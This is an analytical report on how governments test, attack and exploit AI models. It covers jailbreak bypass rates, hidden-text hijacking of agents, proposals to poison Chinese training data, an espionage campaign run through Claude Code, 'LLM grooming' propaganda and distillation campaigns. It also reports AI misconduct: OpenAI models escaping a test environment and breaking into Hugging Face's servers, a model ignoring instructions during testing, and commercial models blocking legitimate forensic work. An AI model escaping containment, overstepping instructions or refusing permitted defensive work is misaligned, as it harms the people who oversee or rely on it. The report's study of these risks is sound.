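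The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST called GLM-5.3, a newer model, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation in October, which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

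In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if customers think open ones are dangerous. But their finding is consistent with AISI's experience with earlier open-weight models. Those models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's testers, who usually just repeated the request when DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task.

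### What each kind of access can establish

How much a government can learn depends on whether it has the model itself, can only send it questions, or has neither.

| Access | Example | What testers can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | GLM-5.2, after download | How often an attack works on that version, and how the model behaves once someone strips out its safeguards | Whether a particular user has retrained it, added filters or connected it to other systems |
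| Query-only | A commercial model that only its maker hosts | How the service responds on the day of the test | Why it fails, and whether the operator has changed it since |
| None | A closed military system | What similar models and published designs suggest | Whether any attack works |

With full access, testers can repeat an attack as often as they like on a model that never changes. They still have to check that their copy behaves like the one in use. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to confirm it had set the model up correctly. An attacker would need to take the same precautions.

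The number of attempts also limits what a run of failures can show. If an attack fails in 100 independent attempts, for example, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. A defender whose agent reads thousands of documents from strangers should not ignore that rate, even though it would be too low to be useful to an attacker who gets one chance.

The British and American institutes UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual tests on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 because of the way the model was hosted. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the company's deadline for releasing the model's parameters. Its estimate of the model's overall cyber skill rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks, so it is less certain than the institutes' estimates for other models. The tests still showed that Kimi K3 completed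 an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Anyone who tests a model through its owner's service exposes the tests to the owner, who can record the questions. This hardly matters to an institute that will publish its results. But an intelligence agency that tried hijacking attacks on a Chinese company's service would show the company which attacks it was working on, and perhaps give it time to block them.

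A government with no access to a foreign system has to test related systems instead. If it learns that a foreign ministry has adapted a known open-weight model, it can test the original and hope that any weaknesses it finds survived the adaptation. The earlier experiments give only weak evidence that they would.

Governments usually have better access to their own country's models than to a rival's, whose developers are unlikely to offer the same help. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, explains that American developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and that some tests cover unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

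### How one test can serve several purposes

Suppose a test shows that hidden text hijacks a foreign model's agents in 40% of attempts. A purchasing official could use the result to reject the model. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support this kind of decision, according to a NIST publications list. A cyber security agency could use the same result to warn companies, and the developer could use it to train a more resistant model. An intelligence service could use it to decide which foreign offices to target.

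An attacker needs the text of a successful attack as well as the success rate. CAISI publishes success rates, but it keeps its hijacking benchmark private, and it developed its automated attack system in-house. There are legitimate reasons for secrecy, since developers could train their models to pass a public test without making them safer in general, and publishing new attacks would help criminals. But secrecy also means that a government has a private collection of working attacks on foreign models, whatever it intends to do with them.

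Public documents do not reveal the intention behind this testing. CAISI says on its official page that it works with intelligence agencies on evaluations, but not whether those agencies receive the attacks or may use them abroad. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 does not state whether CAISI shared its strongest attacks with Z.ai, which could have used them to improve the model. This is not evidence that CAISI supplies offensive operations, but outsiders, including officials in Beijing, cannot rule it out from what CAISI publishes. What governments do with such findings depends on disclosure rules, which a later section covers.

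China has the same opportunity. Its agencies can download open-weight American models such as gpt-oss and test them for as long as they like, and they can buy access to many closed ones.

### The case for a counter-AI doctrine

Some American writers want the government to go beyond testing and adopt a doctrine, a settled plan for when and how to use counter-AI. Jennifer Ewbank, who led digital transformation at the CIA, argues in The Cipher Brief that attackers need only one success, that few people understand both machine learning and security, and that many organisations keep the two kinds of specialist apart. She concludes that the country that masters counter-AI will gain a decisive advantage.

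The "offensive capabilities" Ewbank calls for are red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does, so she is mostly arguing for better defence. She gives no reason to think that attacking a rival's AI would make American AI safer. Slayton's argument that a state can keep up its skills by attacking its own systems suggests that it doesn't need to attack a rival's.

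An opinion article in C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, goes much further and calls for a four-part doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China. The United States would pollute the data that Chinese language models learn from, study the habits of Chinese design teams for clues to their mistakes, exploit the biases of China's leaders, and damage the computers that run its AI.

The proposal to pollute data draws on the strips of aluminium foil that British bombers dropped in the Second World War to fill German radar screens with false echoes. The article suggests that the Pentagon could give new weapons names that are already common online, so that a Chinese model asked about a fighter jet would return celebrity gossip. It also recommends that the government continuously generate misleading material.

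The comparison with radar is less encouraging than it looks. A bomber crew over Germany could quickly see whether searchlights and guns had lost track of them, but nobody in Washington would see a Chinese analyst get a poor answer. The analyst might also just search again using the aircraft's shape or manufacturer. The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues make pollution look easy, but the researchers could measure the effect they had chosen, and the article's plan includes no way to do this. American companies would also take in the same polluted data.

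Britain also held back its foil for more than a year, until July 1943, partly because it feared Germany would copy the trick and use it against British radar. A doctrine for AI would have to deal with the same problem, which the C4ISRNET article does not discuss.

The second proposal rests on Conway's law, the observation that organisations design systems that mirror their own lines of communication. Chuck de Caro, a former researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adds a corollary that a more dogmatic team leaves more openings for sabotage. The article's main example is Google's Gemini, which produced images of Black Nazi soldiers in 2024, and the article supposes that young Chinese military programmers must be making worse mistakes. CAISI's evidence gives this only slight support. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American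 models did, so politics can clearly influence a model, but that does not make a Chinese drone likely to misidentify tanks. GLM-5.2, which comes from the same political system, resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

The third proposal also lacks detail. The article suggests that Xi Jinping's wish for a world-class military by 2027 will push Chinese engineers to rush. That is plausible, and rushed work probably contains more flaws, but an attacker would still have to find out what those flaws are and how to reach them.

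The fourth proposal, physical attack, has the most predictable effects and the least to do with AI. Data centres need power and cooling, and the article points out that pumps and valves are rarely protected. It also discusses microwave weapons that can burn out a drone's chips from about three miles away, and a longer-range type that no military has yet put into service. These attacks don't depend on a model's design, and retraining cannot undo them, but they carry the risks of attacking another country's property. The article even raises the possibility of killing developers, noting that countries have targeted weapons scientists before.

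CAISI's tests show how quickly the less violent options could stop working. In September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model was easy to hijack. By July 2026, a model from another Chinese company withstood all the public attacks in CAISI's collection. The two tests may have differed in their details, and other Chinese models remained weaker, so the results do not prove a general trend. But an operation planned around well-known attacks on Chinese agents could have become unworkable within ten months if the target had switched suppliers.

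Assessing the effect of an attack is just as difficult. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 often reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after testers had told it not to. According to the Straits Times, the researchers warned that checking only the final answer would miss this. They could see what the model had done because they were running it. A state attacking a foreign system from outside would usually see less, and the victim might fake a malfunction to mislead the attacker.

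These replies are weaker against espionage, where an agency can keep trying, than against plans that need a particular failure at a particular time. A government could also prepare for attacks that soon stop working by maintaining people and tools that can find new ones quickly, as CAISI's automated system does, instead of storing old ones. But such a system needs a copy of the target model to test its attacks on. GLM-5.2 is free to download, but someone would first have to steal a closed Chinese military system.

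## Recorded state operations against and through AI systems

Writers have urged states to carry out many more kinds of operation than the public record shows. The record includes an espionage campaign that a Chinese group ran through an American model, a Russian propaganda network that seems to write for chatbots, the mass copying of American models by Chinese companies, and tyres placed on Russian bombers, possibly to confuse missiles. None of these is a confirmed case of one state covertly corrupting another's AI model.

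### Espionage through a commercial model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group it labels GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successes. After getting around Claude's safeguards, the group used Claude Code to look for weaknesses, break in, collect passwords and sort stolen data by intelligence value. It appears to have later handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

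Here the attackers used Claude as a tool against other people's networks, but getting past its safeguards still meant exploiting a design flaw in a foreign model.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Many security researchers doubted this. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called the account "made up" and others thought the company had overstated the incident. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) also covers the dispute. The security expert Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check whether the same group has attacked them. He expected existing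 defences to catch the open-source tools the group mostly relied on.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. In one example from Anthropic's account, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Measured by time, Claude did at least 86% of that job. But people had chosen the targets, built the software that directed Claude and decided which data to take, so Claude's share would be much smaller if measured by important decisions. The 80% to 90% figure is therefore plausible as an estimate of labour saved, but it is a poor guide to how well the campaign would have gone without people.

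Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The day after publication, the company corrected the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Outsiders cannot check this, and an Anthropic employee told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus", which could also cover a group that only sometimes works for the state.

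The operators, whoever they were, took a considerable risk by spying through a rival country's commercial service. Anthropic could see their requests, and it spent ten days mapping the campaign while it banned accounts and warned victims. A more careful intelligence agency could hide its requests from foreign companies by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model would be a few months behind the best. Company reports will therefore tend to cover groups that risked exposure to use the best model. They still cover many groups. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists another Anthropic misuse report, published in September 2026, under 37 group labels, though a label doesn't mean that a state is behind the group.

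### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a large collection of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. According to ITC.ua, Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administered the network. TigerWeb's owner had previously worked for a firm that built websites for the Russian-backed local government. This is good evidence of who runs the sites, but it does not establish who in Moscow, if anyone, directs them.

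The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* describes 182 domains and subdomains targeting at least 74 countries, with clumsy pages and persistently few human visitors. Researchers inferred that the articles are meant for machines to read, and called the tactic large language model (LLM) grooming. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, had told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". Another explanation for the volume is that propagandists exaggerate their reach to justify their budgets.

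Such material can reach a chatbot through its training data, which would be data poisoning, or through a web search the chatbot runs while answering. Search results are easier to clean up, because the chatbot's owner can block a website at any time.

For *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots repeated the false stories 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and otherwise gave no real answer.

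Later studies found lower rates. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Manchester and Bern, repeating each question to allow for random variation. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and checked the sources in each answer. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports the results.

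| Study | What it tested | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 chatbots, 15 false stories from Pravda | Repeated the false story | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same answers | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD | 4 chatbots, 300 answers | Cited any source linked to the Russian state | 18% |
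| Demos | 5 models, 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet | Treated the outlet's claims as legitimate, or endorsed them | 16.6% |

These studies measure different things, and their results depend heavily on the questions used. In the ISD study, neutral questions led to Russian state sources 11% of the time, compared with 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Alyukov and colleagues never got a Pravda link from a question about a well-known claim, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. All 34 links came from narrow questions, 14 of them from questions borrowed from NewsGuard. An audit limited to obscure stories will therefore find far more contamination than an ordinary user would.

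The results also depend on scoring. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation, and of withholding its full questions and scoring rules. NewsGuard also published no results for individual chatbots, which makes its average hard to compare with others because rates can differ widely between chatbots. In the smaller study, Google's Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of answers, while two of its competitors did so in under 4% when tested from Switzerland.

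The same data cast doubt on Pravda's role. Gemini produced about two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site. Microsoft's Copilot cited Pravda in more than a quarter of its answers but seldom endorsed the claims. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, only four used them to support disinformation, though about a third of the rest presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". The ISD study, which defined Russian sources much more broadly, found only two Pravda links.

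Alyukov and colleagues think the better explanation is a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever is available. They point out that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk and doesn't seem to target such gaps. Their argument is persuasive for the network as it was in April 2025, but their sample was small. A state could also exploit data voids deliberately, by inventing a story so specific that no newspaper would bother to deny it. A chatbot would then find only the state's account.

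Demos deliberately used claims of this kind, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Its researchers say the chatbots treated the outlet as reliable partly because of technical details that made its pages look credible to machines. Demos's figure of 16.6% probably overstates what most people would see. OpenAI replied that the tested model was available only to developers and had since been retired, and Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished product.

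There is less evidence about training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, a tiny fraction of the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release. Souly and colleagues needed far fewer than 40,000 documents to plant a backdoor, but shifting a model's answers about a war that thousands of other articles describe is probably much harder.

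DFRLab also tested whether a large open-weight model from Meta had memorised known propaganda, by giving it the opening of an article to continue. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine almost word for word. It could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Most of a Chinese-linked network's articles never entered the archive, because its websites happened to load their text in a way that the archive's software could not read.

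The test could not cover most Pravda articles, which appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab wrote that training data "has already been compromised", and the RT result supports this only in the sense that the data included propaganda. A model that has memorised an article does not necessarily repeat its claims when a user asks an ordinary question. It is still unknown whether Pravda has changed any model's parameters.

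Developers can filter such material out before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, describes removing domains that the EU has sanctioned, including the Pravda network. NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains, so the list needs constant updating, which small developers who rely on public archives may not be able to do.

### The copying of American models

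Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but doing it to a competitor's model, on a large scale and through false accounts, is disputed. The copier gets some of the model's skills without stealing the model file. The weakness is hard to remove because the useful answers a service gives its customers can also be used as training material, and a single request looks harmless.

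In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers.

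Anthropic's case against the companies is fairly detailed. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared MiniMax's activity with its product plans. Other American companies had seen the same actors. The totals are less certain. The copiers used resellers who mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic had to judge which requests came from the copiers.

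The link to the Chinese government is much weaker. Anthropic did not allege that any official had ordered the copying, although it wrote in general terms about foreign labs under the control of the Chinese Communist Party. A White House memo blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the original three, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

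NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that government papers encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. They would have had less reason to ask if the state had been running the collection. On the public evidence, companies are doing the distilling, Beijing probably knew about it, and it serves Beijing's policy. That does not establish that the state directed it, so calling it a state operation would go too far.

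China rejects the allegations. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and said the American advisory was groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

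Anthropic's later figures are larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them for periods of different lengths, so the last column below gives daily averages.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it in 2026 | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
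| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times the figure Anthropic gave in February. Copying may have grown that fast, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it, and the two weeks may have been a peak.

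These numbers don't measure how much the copiers gained. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. The number of answers copied is probably a poor guide to the gain. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described using only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build a set of 10,750 examples, then training an Alibaba model further on that set.

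Providers can make copying less rewarding. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards cut the data copiers obtained by 90% to 99% and might block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. These are the company's own early results, and copiers have probably had little time to adapt.

### Tyres on bombers

In 2023 satellite photographs began to show car tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at their bases. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones, and others thought they hid the aircraft's heat. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered a different explanation, saying that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

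If the tyres were meant to confuse image matching, they were a very cheap form of evasion. Some missiles compare what their camera sees with a stored image of the target, and tyres would break up the aircraft's outline. Nobody doubts that Russia put them there, since the aircraft were on its own airfields, but it is unclear why it did so and whether it worked. The photographs can't show whether a missile ever missed because of the tyres, and Moore was describing vision models in general.

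A proper test would compare how often similar weapons hit tyre-covered and uncovered aircraft. Ukraine may have some of that information, but it has good reason not to publish it, because the results would help Russia decide whether to use more tyres or try something better.

The trick is also visible to anyone who has satellite pictures, so an opponent can retrain its models on aircraft covered in tyres or have a person choose the target. But old tyres cost almost nothing, and a defence that lasts a few months may be worth having in wartime. Both armies also use dummy vehicles and camouflage, which have long fooled people and may fool machines too, so it is difficult to tell when a deception is aimed at an AI system.

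### What silence can show

The Pravda network comes closest to an attempt by one state to corrupt another's models, but it operates openly and nobody has shown that it altered a model. GTG-1002 and the distillers used American models without altering them, and the tyres changed the images a model might receive.

The lack of a confirmed case of covert corruption of a foreign model is good evidence against a large number of clumsy operations, but very weak evidence against a few careful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each operation had a one in five chance of becoming public by now. The chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 1% if there had been 20 operations, but about half if there had been three. If each operation had only a one in 20 chance of exposure, there would be a 36% chance that even 20 operations all stayed hidden.

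State operations against AI systems probably have a low chance of being exposed. A corrupted model doesn't crash, and its mistakes may look like ordinary ones. A military that found a backdoor in its own targeting system would be unlikely to announce it, and might prefer to let the attacker think the backdoor still worked. The lack of known cases could also mean that such operations are too hard or too unreliable to be worth much, as some laboratory evidence suggests, and the public record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

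It is also a record that interested parties have largely written.

| Case | Main public accounts | Interest in the story | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Sells the model, and recommends it for cyber defence | Very little without technical indicators |
| Pravda | NewsGuard, Viginum, academic and think-tank researchers | NewsGuard's business is tracking misinformation | Most of it, since the websites, archive and chatbots are open to tests |
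| Copying | Anthropic, OpenAI, US agencies | Compete with the accused companies, or with China | Published Chinese research, but not the account records |
| Tyres | An American military official | The United States was arming Ukraine | The tyres, but not their effect on missiles |

A source with an interest in its account may still be accurate. In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic admitted that its own product had helped spies break into government agencies, which a company is less likely to have invented because it is embarrassing. Its account of distillation needs more caution, because Anthropic uses the same text to argue for export controls on chips that it already supported. Once other researchers could run similar tests in the Pravda case, the rate of a third began to look like the result of one particular method. Nobody has been able to run similar checks on the accounts of GTG-1002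 or the 16 million exchanges.

All four cases involve Chinese or Russian actors, which also reflects who publishes, since most of the accounts come from American companies and officials or from European researchers. If an American agency had hijacked AI agents in a Chinese ministry, Chinese security officials would be best placed to report it, and they might prefer to say nothing. The claim by China's commerce ministry that American companies have distilled Chinese models may be true, but as reported it included no figures or names.

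## How far countries rely on the same AI systems

A government that keeps a flaw secret endangers its own country only if systems at home share the flaw. Governments generally do not publish lists of the AI models that their hospitals, banks and ministries run, and Fortune (2026) reports that few companies have disclosed using Chinese models. Estimates of exposure therefore rely on indirect measures, such as downloads, spending and the models that researchers name in their papers.

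### What the usage figures measure

Most download figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share AI models. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted every request for the files of about 1,500 leading open-weight language models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted at most one download per user per day. Their main comparison included only models less than a year old.

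Three other sources come closer to measuring actual use. Human Progress reposted CNBC's figures for American companies on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models and counts the tokens, or pieces of text, that the models process. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports data from Ramp, a company that tracks what its business customers spend on AI. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million research articles for models that the researchers had used, not just mentioned.

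| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | All downloads to March 2026 | 1.15 billion for Chinese models, 723 million for American ones |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of new models, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% for Chinese models, 15.8% for American ones |
| Lambert and Brand | New adapted versions on Hugging Face, February 2026 | 70% built on Chinese models |
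| Human Progress | American companies' tokens on OpenRouter, since February 2026 | 30% to 46% a week on Chinese models |
| Nolan | AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms serving open models, July 2026 | 6.1% |
| Dunivin | Papers that used a single model family, 2026 | Chinese open-weight models in 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions and 9.2% of those with no China link |

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Automatic testing software fetches the same small models repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of employees. Longpre and colleagues' stricter count showed China only slightly ahead, but it ended in August 2025, when the gap in Lambert and Brand's count was also small. Both counts also assign downloads to the developer's country, not the downloader's. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of the Chinese total,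 but its 942 million downloads could include many by Chinese users, which would not be evidence of American exposure.

OpenRouter's figures measure actual use of models, and the Chinese share has risen quickly. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, gives an average of 11% for the previous 12 months, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives a higher figure. But the figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because it favours models that are hard to get elsewhere. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reports that in one October week Chinese models processed 87 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens used worldwide, and American models 19 trillion. The remaining 66 trillion are not attributed to any country.

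Price explains part of the difference between tokens and spending. Park estimates that Chinese open models are 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones. If they were 80% cheaper, 46% of tokens would account for only about 15% of spending. Ramp's figure for these platforms is 6.1%, compared with 43.5% for Anthropic and 39.7% for OpenAI. It includes some spending on American open models but leaves out companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers. Most likely, a minority of American firms use Chinese models, but some of those firms use them heavily.

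Dunivin's study is the most useful for estimating exposure because it separates users by country. Non-Chinese open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, had similar shares in both groups: 15.0% of papers from Chinese institutions and 18.5% of papers with no China link. In research, a flaw in a Chinese open-weight model would therefore affect Chinese users about four times as often as others, while a flaw in Llama would affect both about equally. An American agency looking for flaws to use against China would do better with Qwen than with Llama, although Qwen's 9.2% share of papers with no China link is not negligible. Researchers may choose models differently from banks or power companies.

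European data are more limited. ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI*, based on a survey of about 1,500 German firms in spring 2026, found that companies mostly provide AI through commercial licences and use open-source tools somewhat less. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports a 2025 survey in which 87% of EU respondents and 71% of Americans were willing to use Chinese models, though more than half would do so only on computers outside China's control. Running a model on such computers protects users' data from the Chinese operator but does not remove design flaws, because the model's parameters are the same wherever it runs.

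A scan by the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 self-hosted AI systems exposed to the internet, according to The Biggish. This is the closest thing to a count of deployments, but the scan misses every system behind a firewall, so it probably over-represents careless owners.

### Models inside other products

A user may not know which model a product uses. Thomson Reuters has built a document-review model on Qwen, and the legal AI company Harvey has built one on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to Nolan. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Singapore's national AI programme also builds on Qwen. Some of this year's largest American models build on Chinese ones or use material from Chinese labs, according to a Hugging Face report described in Global Times' *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*.

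Counts of adapted models depend on the labels developers add when they publish a model. Quartz reports more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" is included. Neither number includes models that companies adapt but never publish, which are probably the ones that matter most to their business.

### Shared code, data and chips

Models from different countries often run on the same code. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* says thousands of commercial AI systems worldwide are built on PyTorch and two other open-source toolkits. Weaknesses in such code are mostly ordinary software flaws, but they can affect both attackers and defenders until someone patches them.

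Attackers repeatedly targeted this shared code in 2026. In April someone published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, an add-on with more than 3 million downloads a month, without changing its source code. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite Miasma, a worm that poisoned software repositories and AI coding tools in June, and warn that poisoned material may end up in the training data of new models. According to Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*, Amazon's cloud division says that attackers pose as helpful volunteers, contribute useful code for a while and then add malware that stays dormant until some condition is met. They also plant evidence to persuade AI reviewers that the code is safe.

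Amazon's security chief is especially worried about China and Russia, but that is an opinion about who is well placed to carry out these attacks, and Amazon has a commercial interest because it sells a tool that scans for malicious code. Techzine quotes Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who at the start of the year predicted a major AI-driven attack on open-source infrastructure and some months later conceded that it had not happened yet. These attacks are as hard for a state to aim at one country as poisoned web pages are, because Chinese and American developers use the same toolkits.

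Shared training data is harder to trace. Longpre and colleagues found that models with openly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. A buyer often cannot tell whether two models learned from the same poisoned pages. For chips, Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and note that both depend on factories in Taiwan. This doesn't show how many systems use the same chip design, which would determine how far a hardware flaw spread.

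### The Hugging Face investigation

Usage figures can also miss a model that people turn to only in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested on hacking escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later.

Ondrejka (2026) writes in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that investigators at Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events with leading commercial models. This required giving the models attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours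 a job that usually takes days. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to military commands and would benefit from the wider access he calls for, but Aspen Digital gives the same account of why the commercial models failed.

The case shows how an American agency could put an American company at risk by keeping an attack on GLM-5.2 secret. The logs of a break-in may contain text that the intruder wrote to hijack the model reading them, as in the case that Check Point's manager described. CAISI's testers never hijacked GLM-5.2 with publicly known attacks. But if the agency had a better attack and an intruder had found it too, the agency's silence would have left the company's investigators open to deception during the break-in. This is one incident, at a company with unusual expertise in running open models, so it doesn't show how often defenders will need a foreign model.

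### Access that a government can withdraw

Closed models carry a different risk, discussed in Woodward and Rogoyski's article, that users can lose access to them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including those working in the United States, access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and international access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

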